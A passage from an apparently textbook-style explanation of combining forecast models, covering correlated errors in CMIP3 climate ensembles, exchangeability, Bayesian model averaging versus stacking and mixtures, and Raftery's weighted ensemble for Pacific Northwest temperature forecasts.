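K_eff = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With a correlation of 0.25 between model errors, the average of 22 models has an error of 0.53σ, compared with 0.21σ for independent models. The 22 models are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this number above four.

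| Number of models | Error if independent | Error if ρ = 0.25 | Effective number if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.63σ | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.57σ | 3.1 |
| 22 | 0.21σ | 0.53σ | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50σ | 4.0 |

Knutti and colleagues found this pattern in the CMIP3 models. They averaged random subsets of the models and compared each average with surface temperatures for 1980–1999. The error fell considerably as the subsets grew to about five models, but hardly at all beyond ten. An average of infinitely many models of the same quality would still have about half the typical error of a single model, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25 between model errors. With 22 models, the remaining error was two to three times as large as it would have been if the errors were independent. Almost all pairs of models had positively correlated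 errors, and the correlation reached 0.9 for some pairs from the same institution.

Averaging also reduced the largest errors less than the small ones. Knutti and colleagues attribute many of the largest errors to known weaknesses the models share. For example, the grids are too coarse to accurately represent mountains or the rise of cold water along some coasts, and another model with an equally coarse grid would have the same errors.

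Under the truth-centred reading, the correlation between models' errors is zero. Under the same-population reading, a model's error is mᵢ − T = eᵢ − e₀. The e₀ term is the same for every model and contributes half of the error variance, so the correlation is 0.5 even though the models are independent draws. The value of about 0.25 lies between these two, which implies that the observed temperatures were closer to the centre of the ensemble than a typical model was. This agrees with the slight dome in the rank histograms.

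Despite its shared errors, the average of an ensemble often matches observations better than most of its members do. The IPCC explained in 2007 that this should be expected to the extent that the models' errors are independent. But the average has an advantage even when they are not. Annan and Hargreaves point out that, for any set of numbers, the mean squared error of the members equals the squared error of their average plus their mean squared distance from that average. If the temperature in the five-model example turned out to be 30 degrees, the members' mean squared error would be 7.8. The average of 29 degrees would have a squared error of 1, and the members' mean squared distance from it would be the other 6.8. Since that distance is never negative, the squared error of the average can never exceed the members' mean squared error. The average's good performance is therefore not evidence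 that the models are independent or centred on the truth.

The effective number of models in an ensemble describes how far averaging reduces the error. It does not justify treating the models as that many independent estimates scattered around the truth, because a shared error can push them all to the same side. Annan and Hargreaves criticize a study by Pennell and Reichler, which estimated that CMIP3 contained eight "effectively independent" models. If these were eight independent estimates scattered around the truth, the chance that all of them erred in the same direction would be 1 in 128. The full range of CMIP3 sensitivities, 2.1 to 4.4 degrees, would then be a 99 percent interval, which Annan and Hargreaves consider unrealistic given the limitations all climate models share.

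### Widening the spread

Shared defects can also make the spread too small. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins worked out how much to widen it. They use the same-population reading, in which the future climate has a distribution with variance σ², but allow the models to be correlated draws from it. The models then tend to deviate from its centre in the same direction, so the differences between them reflect only the part of the deviation that they do not share. This part has variance (1 − r)σ², where r is the correlation between any two models. Dividing the ensemble variance by 1 − r therefore recovers σ².

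This r differs from the correlation ρ between errors. In the same-population reading with independent models, r is zero and ρ is 0.5. The value of 0.25 that fits the CMIP3 temperature errors therefore cannot be used to widen the spread.

The five forecasts of warming, which ranged from 2.0 to 4.4 degrees, had a standard deviation of 0.97 degrees. It would rise to 1.12 degrees if r were 0.25, to 1.37 if r were 0.5 and to 1.94 if r were 0.75. Jewson and Hawkins applied the same values of r to 15 models' projections of temperature in the United Kingdom. Because chance variations in separate models should be unrelated, they also tried widening only the differences between models and leaving internal variability unchanged, which gave a smaller increase.

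Jewson and Hawkins had "no real idea" what the correlation should be, and suggested it might be as high as 0.99, which would make the standard deviation ten times as large. They described their method as replacing an arbitrary widening of the spread with an arbitrary choice of correlation. To estimate the correlation, they proposed tuning each model only on data up to 1980, forecasting the years to 2010, and repeating this with cut-off dates five years apart. This would provide only four cases for forecasts 15 years ahead.

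The slightly domed histograms found by Annan and Hargreaves seem to be evidence against widening the ensemble's spread. Jewson and Hawkins would reply that groups have worked so hard to fit their models to the past climate that a good fit is little guide to the errors in a prediction. They disagree about whether a test on the present climate applies to the future, and a better histogram of the present climate could not settle that. Knutti and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between a model's present errors and its future warming, which gives some reason to doubt that such a test applies.

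### Which models depend on one another

The formulas above use the same correlation for every pair of models, although some pairs are much more alike than others. Modelling groups share code, literature, parameterizations and test data. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) gives the example of CICE, a sea-ice model that several climate models contain. Pirtle (2010) warns that "agreement without independence is not confirmatory".

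Abramowitz and colleagues point out, however, that models ought to agree where the physics is well established, as it is for the laws of fluid motion. Similarity matters only in the processes that observations do not constrain well. Two models may treat clouds differently but use the same ocean component, so they may be dependent for one question and nearly independent for another.

Researchers have looked for dependence between models in their history and in their output. A study by Boé, described in the review, counted the components that models shared, such as the atmosphere, ocean, land surface and sea ice. Even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. But version numbers don't reliably show how much code has changed, and many groups do not publish their code. Comparing output avoids this problem, but two models can give similar results because both are accurate.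 Giving similar models less weight would then reduce the influence of accurate models.

Annan and Hargreaves define two models as independent, for a particular researcher, if learning the output of one would not help the researcher predict the output of the other, given the ensemble as a whole. They tested this on 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs whose members came from the same institution. After seeing the map from one model, a researcher had to identify the map from the other model in its pair among 24 unlabelled maps. Guessing at random gives the correct map a probability of 0.04, while assigning higher probabilities to maps that resemble the first one gives it about 0.09 on average. Models from the same institution are therefore not independent, so the ensemble is not fully exchangeable for a researcher who knows the models' names.

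The same test does not penalize accidental resemblance. A French model and one from the American laboratory GFDL had unusually similar temperature maps but no obvious common history, so a researcher would not have predicted the similarity. Annan and Hargreaves suggest that such agreement may reflect something real about the climate.

As a general rule, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model from each institution. They would leave out near-copies submitted by different institutions, and keep a second model from the same institution if it takes a clearly different approach. This brings the ensemble closer to exchangeability without having to measure dependence, though it will work less well as institutions borrow more from one another. More elaborate schemes weight each model by its independence.

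### Whether an ensemble must be a random sample

No one draws climate models at random, and it is unclear what population they would come from. Jebeile and Crucifix discuss two candidates. One is all possible combinations of model components and parameterizations, in which case a computer could in principle assemble models from the available parts. The other is expert judgements about how to represent the climate, with each modelling team supplying one. An ensemble of opportunity is not a random sample of either population. Some philosophers conclude that applying statistics to such an ensemble is a mistake in principle.

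An opposing argument in the philosophy of science is that random sampling is useful but not essential. For example, a physicist might estimate the radius of the Earth by timing a pendulum. Air currents, timing errors and variations in the rock below all disturb the readings. The physicist represents these disturbances with a random error term, even though the readings were not drawn from any actual population. The inference is sound if this statistical model gives approximately the right probability of the readings for each possible radius. Random sampling makes such a statistical model easy to justify. Without it, one needs other evidence about how the data relate to the quantity being estimated, and the same applies when the data come from climate models.

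Researchers estimate the contribution of greenhouse gases to past warming by comparing the observed pattern of warming with the pattern that climate models simulate for greenhouse gases alone. The models disagree somewhat about that pattern, so some researchers use a probability distribution based on the ensemble instead of treating the average as exact. They must choose between two statistical models of error: the classical model, in which the data scatter around the truth (the truth-centred reading), and the Berkson model, in which the truth scatters around the average of the data (the same-population reading). Comparisons with observations favour the Berkson model, and on test data with known properties, this kind of method was generally more accurate than one that ignored the uncertainty in the pattern.

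In principle, the argument is a persuasive reply to the objection. An ensemble can be useful even if nobody sampled it at random, just as a poll with an unrepresentative sample can be useful to someone who knows how it is unrepresentative. Each use still needs its own justification. Observations of past warming can support a statistical model of past warming, but applying that model to 2100 assumes that the real climate will relate to the climate models then as it does now.

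### Why exchangeability cannot identify the correct model

Even an ensemble that met every condition for exchangeability would give only event probabilities. A forecaster might have years of forecasts from models A to E and a perfectly flat rank histogram. If someone shuffled the five names at random on each day in the archive, each day's sorted forecasts would stay the same, so every observation would keep its rank and the histogram would not change. The histogram would look the same whether E had been the most accurate model or the least accurate, so it cannot show which model to trust.

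Exchangeability implies that the five models are equally likely to be the best, but only because it means treating them alike from the start. Once the forecaster learns that E has a better record than A, knowing which model is which becomes informative, and the members are no longer exchangeable. Forecasters can use such information when each member comes from the same source each day, as in the University of Washington's ensemble for the Pacific Northwest.

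The same-population reading treats the real temperature as a sixth draw from the population that produced the five forecasts. It does not imply that one of the models is correct, because a sixth draw will almost never exactly equal any of the other five. The chance of passing 30 degrees could be 40 percent, and the forecasts perfectly calibrated, even if all five models were wrong.

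## Bayesian model averaging and its assumption that one model is true

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines the models' probability distributions, weighting each model by its probability from Bayes' rule. BMA assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is true. When none of them is, the weights still add up to one, but they are no longer the probabilities that each model is true, and the combined forecast may be worse than a simple mixture of the same models.

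### Computing a model probability

Most models contain unknown constants, or parameters, and the likelihood in Bayes' rule depends on their values. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gave to the observed data, averaged over its parameters, with each value counting in proportion to its prior probability. If θ stands for the parameters of model k, then

p(data | Mₖ) = ∫ p(data | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

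Suppose a model has one uncertain constant with four possible values, all equally probable at first. The observed data have a probability of 0.08 with one of these values, 0.02 with another and practically zero with the other two. The model's marginal likelihood is the average over all four values, 0.025, so the values that fit poorly lower it. A rival model with no uncertain constants gives the same data a probability of 0.04. If the two models started with equal priors, the rival now has a probability of about 62 percent, even though the first model fits the data twice as well with its best value.

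This makes model probabilities sensitive to priors that hardly affect the forecasts. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. Its prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, because all three curves are almost flat between −1 and 1. But the wider curves put less prior probability in that interval, which divides the model's marginal likelihood by roughly 10 or 100. If the model had a 50 percent probability against a single rival, it would fall to about 9 percent with a standard deviation of 100, or 1 percent with 1,000.

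In the blog post *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, the statistician Andrew Gelman considers this the main problem with the method because the data cannot test how wide such a prior should be.

A forecaster who wants to compute model probabilities therefore needs four things:

1. A fixed list of candidates. The probabilities add up to one over the list, so adding a model can change all of them.
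2. A stated prior for each model and for the parameters inside it.
3. A probability from each model for the data, which for a physical model requires an added distribution of errors.
4. Data that bear on the quantity being forecast, as recent surface temperatures hardly did for the warming projected in CMIP3.

How strongly an observation favours one model over another can depend heavily on the error distribution that the forecaster adds to the physical models. Suppose model A forecast 26 degrees, model C forecast 28, and the temperature was 27.5. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, this observation favours C by 2.7 to 1. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it favours C by only 1.3 to 1. Over thirty independent days like this one, the odds would multiply to about ten trillion to one with the smaller standard deviation and 1,800 to one with the larger.

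### What "correct" can mean

In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), a model is true in the statistical sense if its probabilities match those of the process that produces the data. A weaker claim is that a model is the closest to the truth among the candidates, even if it is still far from it. A model can also be adequate for a particular purpose. For example, a town deciding whether to open a cooling shelter needs a model that is rarely wrong about whether the temperature will pass 30 degrees, even if its rainfall forecasts are poor.

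At most one of several different models can be true, but several can be adequate, or none. Their probabilities of adequacy therefore need not add up to one. Bayes' rule applied to a list of rival models computes neither these probabilities nor the probability that each model is the closest. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, point out that a model may receive a high probability "simply because the alternatives are worse."

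Statisticians classify problems by how the listed models relate to the truth, using terms from a 1994 textbook by Bernardo and Smith. A problem is M-closed if one of the listed models is true, although nobody knows which. It is M-open if none of them is true and nobody can write down the true model. The M-complete case is intermediate: the analyst has a better model but leaves it off the list, perhaps because it is too hard to compute or explain. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) notes that the definition of M-open is imprecise, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a given problem is M-open or M-complete. This disagreement matters little for BMA, because the list lacks the true model in both cases.

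Multi-model ensembles of the weather and climate are not M-closed, because every member's grid and cloud formulas introduce errors. Yao (2019) writes in *Bayesian Aggregation* that there is little reason to believe any model reflects the truth, except in rare situations such as computer simulations in which the researcher wrote the process that generates the data. The same holds outside physics for Large Language Bayes, a method in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models. According to *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them.

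### Where the probability goes when every model is false

If all the candidates are false, model probability usually concentrates on the one closest to the truth, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is how far a model's log score falls, on average, below that of the true distribution. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, or of the probability density for a continuous quantity such as temperature. Higher scores are better, and no forecast can beat the true distribution on average.

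The result follows from Bayes' rule. Each new observation multiplies the odds of model A against model B by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, which adds the difference between their log scores to the log odds. Over many independent observations, the average addition approaches B's divergence from the truth minus A's. If A is closer to the truth, this difference is positive and the odds in favour of A grow exponentially. This happens whether A is true or only less wrong than B, because the odds depend only on the difference between the models' scores. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions for a finite list of models: every divergence is finite, one model is strictly the closest, and every model has a prior above zero.

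Suppose a quantity's departure from its normal value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Models A and B both forecast bell curves with the right variance, but both are false because their means are 0.4 and −0.5. For such models the divergence is half the squared error in the mean, so it is 0.08 for A and 0.125 for B. The expected log odds in favour of A therefore grow by 0.045 per observation. If the two models started with equal odds, the expected log odds reach 4.5 after 100 observations, which corresponds to odds of about 90 to 1 and a model probability of 99 percent for A.

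Yet a mixture of the two models predicts much better than A does. A mixture gives each outcome a weighted average of the two models' probability densities. Its log score has no simple formula, but numerical calculation puts the best weights at about 56 percent for A and 44 percent for B.

| Forecast | Average log score | Shortfall from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | −1.419 | 0 |
| Model A | −1.499 | 0.080 |
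| Model B | −1.544 | 0.125 |
| Half A, half B | −1.428 | 0.009 |
| 56 percent A, 44 percent B | −1.427 | 0.008 |

The best mixture removes about nine tenths of A's shortfall, because A's forecasts are too high and B's are too low. An outcome above 1.5 occurs 6.7 percent of the time. Model A gives it a probability of 13.6 percent, as BMA eventually does, while the best mixture gives it 8.6 percent.

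The odds of 90 to 1 also overstate the strength of the evidence. They correspond to a sample whose average is exactly zero, but the log odds vary between samples with a standard deviation of 9. In about 31 percent of samples of 100, the odds favor B, although A is always the closer model. To avoid this overconfidence, Choi and colleagues propose treating each model's log scores as data and estimating the average difference between models, along with its standard error. In the sample with an average of zero, A's scores are better by 0.045 per observation with a standard error of 0.09, which gives a probability of only about 69 percent that A is closer.

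The problem is worse when two models are equally far from the truth, as they would be if their means were 0.5 and −0.5. The log odds then wander at random and tend to move further from zero as the data accumulate, so chance determines which model is favoured. After 100 observations there is a 77 percent chance that one of the models has a probability above 95 percent, and after 10,000 observations the chance is 98 percent.

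BMA can also give a model a high probability even when there is clear evidence against it. In the sample of 100 with an average of zero, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so it lies four standard errors from A's mean. An ordinary test would reject A, even though BMA gives it a probability of 99 percent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends checking separately whether the favoured model is adequate, for example by comparing the observations with data the model would be expected to produce.

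The closest model by this measure isn't always the most useful. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes KL divergence as particularly sensitive to outliers and contaminated data. In the example, a single faulty reading of −10 would shift the log odds by about 9 towards B, cancelling the evidence for A that 199 ordinary observations provide on average.

### Minka's argument

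In 2000 Pedro Domingos compared several ways of combining models on standard data sets, found that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) did worst, and suggested that the method might be flawed. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the results were unsurprising. He described BMA as "soft model selection" and argued that its only flaw is people's belief that it combines models.

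BMA forecasts what will happen next on the assumption that exactly one of the models generated all the data. It spreads weight over several models only because there are too few data to identify that one. As more data distinguish the models better, the weight moves towards a single model. Someone who wants to combine models hopes instead that they will compensate for one another's errors, and this benefit remains when data are plentiful.

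The two formulas make the contrast precise. BMA gives a whole record of observations y₁, y₂ and so on the probability

Σₖ P(Mₖ) × Πₜ pₖ(yₜ)

where Π means the product over all the observations. Each model has to account for the entire record alone, and the averaging comes afterwards. A mixture with fixed weights wₖ gives the record the probability

Πₜ Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yₜ)

so the averaging takes place anew for every observation. A model that does badly on some days costs the mixture little if another does well on those days, but under BMA the bad days count against it permanently.

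Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each of three models uses a different circle and predicts that a point belongs to the class if it lies inside that circle. A majority vote of the models is always right. BMA becomes less accurate as the training data increase, because it shifts its weight to the model that uses the topmost circle, which is slightly more accurate than the other two. According to Minka, BMA would eventually give all the weight to the better model even if the error rates were 20 percent and 19.99 percent.

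The benefit of a mixture depends on whether the models' errors offset each other. Model probabilities do not measure this, because they depend only on how well each model performs on its own. If B's mean in the two-model example had been 0.5 instead of −0.5, its divergence would still be 0.125 and the expected log odds would still grow by 0.045 per observation. But both models would then err upwards, and no mixture of them could beat A.

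### Clarke's comparison with stacking

The practical harm from assuming that one model is true depends on how far the truth is from the listed models, and in which direction. Clarke (2003) studied this with simulated data in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*. Stacking chooses the weights that give the best combined forecast on cases held back from fitting, so its weights need not be model probabilities.

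The opening experiment has three candidate models. Each predicts an outcome from three explanatory variables, and no two models share a variable. Clarke generated data from four true models, with 100 observations in each data set, and measured the average squared distance between the estimated coefficients and the true ones, so lower values are better. The last column gives the result of using only the most probable model.

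| Scenario | True model | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of the candidates | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| B | Variables from all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | Variables from two candidates and one that no candidate has | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| D | Variables from one candidate and two that no candidate has | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA does best in scenario A, where the list contains the true model. In B and C, the truth combines parts of different candidates, which stacking can imitate. BMA is also slightly better in D, although no candidate is true. There, one candidate is clearly the closest to the truth, and the missing variables act as extra noise that no weighting of the candidates could remove.

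BMA's error was almost the same in B, C and D, while stacking's error varied. Clarke infers that BMA depends mainly on how far the nearest candidate is from the truth, and that stacking depends mainly on how the candidates are arranged around the truth.

A small departure of the truth from the listed models can reverse the ranking of BMA and stacking. In another experiment, the true outcome was a sum of three variables, and the list included a model with exactly that form. BMA had an error of 0.043, compared with 0.045 for the best version of stacking. Clarke then raised one of the three variables to the power 0.8 and another to the power 1.2. BMA's error rose to 6.25, compared with 4.53 for the best version of stacking. However, when the list contained every subset of four variables, BMA usually matched or beat stacking unless the truth included a term that the list could not represent well,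 such as a square.

These are regressions with artificial data, and the sizes of the errors do not apply to weather models. The pattern is still relevant, because a multi-model ensemble resembles scenarios B and C if different models are good at different processes. Clarke advises starting with a wide range of dissimilar models and a method such as stacking, narrowing the range as data accumulate, and switching to BMA once the remaining candidates are close to the truth.

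### Averaging over combinations

Minka's conclusion is compatible with using Bayesian methods, because BMA can be applied to a list of combinations of models instead of single models. In the two-model example, the list might contain the mixtures with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of A. The probability would then concentrate on the mixture with 60 percent of A, which is the nearest to the best one. The 60 percent would be A's share of the mixture, not the probability that A is true, since A is false.

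In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues test this idea on classification problems. They first show how quickly ordinary BMA concentrates its weight. Under a common assumption about errors, a model that classifies 95 of 100 examples correctly receives 17 times the weight of one that classifies 94 correctly.

They then trained ten decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree could have a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of weights. They gave every combination the same prior probability and used the data to calculate its posterior probability in the same way as for a single model. The final prediction averages over all the combinations.

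Over 50 data sets, this method averaged 83.9 percent accuracy. BMA averaged 81.6 percent, below the 82.4 percent of a single tree. Bagging and boosting, two standard methods that combine trees without computing model probabilities, averaged 82.8 and 83.6 percent. The advantage over BMA supports Minka's diagnosis, because both methods used the same ten trees and the same Bayesian calculation. The advantage over boosting was not statistically significant.

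### The defence of BMA

In 1999, analysts who didn't use BMA usually picked one model and ignored the possibility that it was the wrong one. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argued in *Bayesian model averaging* that this makes people overconfident, and that BMA provides a coherent way to account for uncertainty about the model. In their examples, BMA also predicted new data better.

David Draper, commenting on the article, thought the gains were sometimes modest. In a study of patients with cirrhosis, 81 percent of the patients BMA had classed as high-risk died, compared with 75 and 72 percent for two methods that selected a single model. Draper called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA" because each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

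A forecaster is coherent if updating on January's data and then on February's gives the same model probabilities as using both months at once. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) uses this property to justify Bayesian updating even with a model known to be false. For anyone who accepts the log score as the measure of fit, Bayes' rule gives the distribution that best balances closeness to the prior against fit to the data. This is a reasonable defence of the update, but it changes the meaning of the model probabilities, which now express a preference among the listed models. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) likewise says that a coherent Bayesian can calculate only relative probabilities within the given class of models.

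In the blog post about the method's difficulties, the astronomer David Hogg told Gelman he agreed that no scientific model is literally true, but argued that science aims to match the distribution of the data with a simpler model. If BMA converges on the model that does this best, it does what scientists want. This argument falls short for forecasting because, in the two-model example, a mixture of A and B matches the distribution of the data better than either model, and BMA cannot converge on that mixture unless it is on the list of models.

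*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) proves that BMA leads to optimal decisions if the true process is among the candidate models. Yao shows that if one of the models is true and BMA's probabilities describe our actual beliefs, those probabilities are also the weights that maximize the expected log score, so stacking and BMA have the same target.

BMA also has a guarantee that holds even when every model is false. The probability it gives to the whole record is a sum with one term for each model, the model's prior times the probability that model gave to the record. The sum can't be smaller than the best model's term, so with 37 equally probable climate models it is at least one thirty-seventh of the probability the best model gave. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, express this in log scores. BMA's total score trails that of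 the best single model by at most the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that model's prior, which is 3.6 for the 37 models, however long the record.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is guaranteed to score nearly as well as the best single model, but this guarantee does not extend to the best mixture of models. With models A and B, BMA's total score would trail the better of the two by at most 0.69, but over 10,000 observations the best mixture would be expected to beat A by about 720.

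Waxman and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with 15 predictors. When each of 15 models used only one predictor, so that none was true, a version of stacking that updates its weights after every observation did far better than BMA. When one of the models was true, stacking did nearly as well as BMA. But the practical gain can be small. In a test with 100 models of stock-market returns, the best versions of stacking had a median score of 3.46, compared with 3.44 for BMA.

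A forecaster who cannot tell whether the list contains a nearly true model can use both BMA and stacking. Waxman and colleagues run the two side by side and weight their forecasts with a second layer of BMA. If BMA and stacking start with equal weights and the K models have equal priors, the combined forecast's total score is at most log K + log 2 below that of the best single model. If stacking proves clearly better, the weight moves to it.

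Yao and colleagues would ideally replace separate models with one larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, and Gelman has the same preference. In *To select or not to select*, Riha et al. (2026) compare this approach with model selection, BMA and stacking in a simple case where one model includes an effect and the other leaves it out. Over the range of effect sizes they considered, the full model with a suitable prior had the best expected performance, although it could overfit when the true effect was small. Building a larger model is easy when the candidates differ by one term in an equation. But there is no obvious way to do it for two weather models with different grids, numerical methods and cloud formulas, so forecasters usually have to combine their outputs.

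## Weights fitted to a record of past forecasts

Weather forecasters can combine several models without knowing which is closest to the truth. They choose weights that would have worked well on past days, which often makes the combined forecast much more reliable. But a fitted weight describes how often a model was useful in those past cases, given the other models available, not the probability that the model is correct.

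### The four steps

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Correct each member's bias. If model A has been 1.5 degrees too cold on average, add 1.5 degrees to its forecast.
2. Turn each corrected forecast into a probability distribution. If A's remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, replace its single figure with a bell curve of that width.
3. Choose the weights with which the mixture of these curves would have scored best on past cases.
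4. Test the result on new cases.

Some models forecast cold days too cold and warm days too warm, an error that adding a constant cannot correct. Forecasters therefore usually fit a straight line, a + b × forecast, to past pairs of forecasts and observations. A slope b below one pulls the forecast towards the long-run average. If a model has no skill, b is about zero and the corrected forecast is that average every day.

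The test on new cases matters because the procedure estimates many numbers, so it can partly fit chance features of the past cases that will not recur. Five members need five intercepts, five slopes, four free weights (the fifth follows from the others) and at least one width, for a total of at least 15 numbers.

### Scoring rules and stacking

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose the chance of passing 30 degrees is 63 percent. A simple rule might set the score equal to the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Stating 63 percent would then earn 0.53 on average, but stating 100 percent would earn 0.63, so exaggerating gives a better score. The log score is proper, and under it stating 63 percent earns −0.66 on average,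 which is better than the −0.92 earned by stating 90 percent.

The log score depends only on the forecast's probability density at the outcome, and for continuous quantities it is essentially the only proper rule that does. It heavily penalizes a forecast that gave almost no probability to what happened. A common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible threshold, it squares the difference between the forecast probability that the temperature stays below the threshold and what happened (one if it did, zero if not), then adds up the squares. The CRPS therefore penalizes a near miss less than a wide one.

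The choice of score can change which model looks best. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared GraphCast and Pangu, two weather models trained on past data. GraphCast had smaller errors in single forecasts, but the two models' ensembles were nearly tied on the CRPS.

Stacking makes the third step precise. For each past case i, the analyst fits each model to all the other cases and notes the probability density pₖ,₋ᵢ(yᵢ) that it then gives to the outcome yᵢ. The weights are the ones that maximize

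Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ,₋ᵢ(yᵢ)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Leaving out case i prevents a flexible model from earning weight by memorizing the data. In principle this means refitting every model once per case, but Yao and colleagues show how to approximate the result from a single fit. If the cases form a time series, Yao recommends fitting each model only to earlier data, because a real forecaster does not have the later data.

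### The Pacific Northwest forecasts

Raftery and colleagues developed a similar method for the University of Washington's ensemble, which ran one regional model from five starting states. Three of these (AVN, ETA and NGM) came from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), one (GEM) from the Canadian Meteorological Centre, and one (NOGAPS) from the US Navy.

The raw ensemble's range was far too narrow. It contained only 29 percent of the observed temperatures and 54 percent of the observed air pressures, while the range of a calibrated five-member ensemble would contain 66.7 percent. Raftery and colleagues consider too small a spread practically inevitable for most ensembles, which represent only some of the sources of error.

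Their forecast distribution is a mixture with one bell curve for each member:

p(y | f₁, …, f_K) = Σₖ wₖ gₖ(y | fₖ)

Here fₖ is the forecast of member k, and gₖ is a bell curve centred on the corrected forecast aₖ + bₖfₖ, with a standard deviation σ that is the same for all members. Raftery and colleagues estimated each a and b by regression, then chose the weights and σ that made the past observations most probable. This maximizes the mixture's total log score, which is the sum, over past cases, of the logarithm of the mixture's density at the observation. Stacking has the same aim, except that it leaves out each case in turn, which they did not do.

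No formula gives the best weights directly, so Raftery and colleagues used expectation-maximization, a method that improves a first guess in repeated rounds. Each round has two steps. The expectation step takes each past case and calculates the probability that each member was the best one, given the observation y and the current guess:

zₖ = wₖ gₖ(y | fₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(y | fⱼ)

The maximization step sets each member's weight to the average of its zₖ over all the cases. It also sets σ² to the average squared error, weighted by zₖ. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the rounds end when the numbers barely change. The method can stop at a local maximum, so the starting guess can matter. Finally, Raftery and colleagues adjusted σ to give the best CRPS on the training cases.

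They refitted everything for each forecast, using the most recent 25 days of data from the whole region. A shorter window adapts faster when the weather pattern or the ensemble changes, but a longer one gives more precise estimates. They tried windows of 10 to 60 days and found little gain beyond 25 days.

### One forecast for Packwood

Raftery and colleagues illustrate the method with a temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, on 14 June 2000. After correction, two of the five members predicted about 285 kelvins (12 °C) and the other three predicted 291 or 292. The observed temperature was 292.6 kelvins, above all five forecasts.

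| Member | Corrected forecast (K) | Typical error in training (K) | Weight | Probability of having been best that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | 285.2 | 3.11 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| ETA | 291.2 | 3.17 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| NGM | 292.4 | 3.22 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GEM | 290.8 | 3.36 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| NOGAPS | 285.5 | 3.49 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the result of applying the expectation step to the observation, assuming that σ is 2.7 kelvins, which is consistent with the average width of the method's intervals. The model with the largest weight, AVN, missed by 7.4 kelvins, while NGM, with the smallest, missed by 0.2.

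The weighted average of the five forecasts is 288.4 kelvins, which is 4.2 kelvins too low and less accurate than the unweighted average of 289.0. The full distribution, which has two peaks, one for each group of forecasts, does better because its 90 percent interval contains the observation. With σ at 2.7 kelvins, this interval would run from about 282 to 295 kelvins.

The variance of the mixture has two parts:

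variance = Σₖ wₖ (corrected forecast k − weighted average)² + σ²

The between-forecast variance measures how far the members differ, and the within-forecast variance is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was best. At Packwood the between-forecast variance was 8.5 square kelvins and the assumed σ adds 7.3, so the total variance is 15.8 and the standard deviation is 4.0 kelvins. On an average day the five forecasts covered a range of 2.5 kelvins, so the between-forecast variance was only about 1 square kelvin.

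The split explains why a wide spread can go with a larger error even though the ensemble is far too narrow. The spread is part of the variance, so the variance rises with it. But the spread alone does not include σ², which is the larger part on most days.

### How much the forecasts improved

The fitted mixture was almost perfectly calibrated for temperature. The table compares it with the raw ensemble range and with an interval that is the same every day, based on the observed temperatures for the whole period.

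| Interval | Observations inside (%) | Average width (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble range (should contain 66.7%) | 28.7 | 2.5 |
| Fitted mixture, 66.7% interval | 66.9 | 5.3 |
| Same interval every day, 66.7% | 66.7 | 17.2 |
| Fitted mixture, 90% interval | 90.0 | 9.6 |
| Same interval every day, 90% | 90.0 | 28.3 |

The mixture's 90 percent intervals were about a third as wide as the fixed ones, so the better calibration did not come from wider intervals. Results for air pressure were similar, with 65.4 and 90.4 percent of observations inside the two intervals. The 90.0 percent for temperature slightly overstates the mixture's calibration, because Raftery and colleagues chose the 25-day window using the same cases. Each forecast still used only earlier data.

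The gain was smaller for the single best estimate of the temperature. The typical error fell 7 percent, from 3.15 kelvins for the best raw member to 2.94 for the mixture's weighted average. Correcting the best member's bias alone reduced its error to 3.01, two thirds of the improvement. Combining the members accounted for the rest.

### What a fitted weight means

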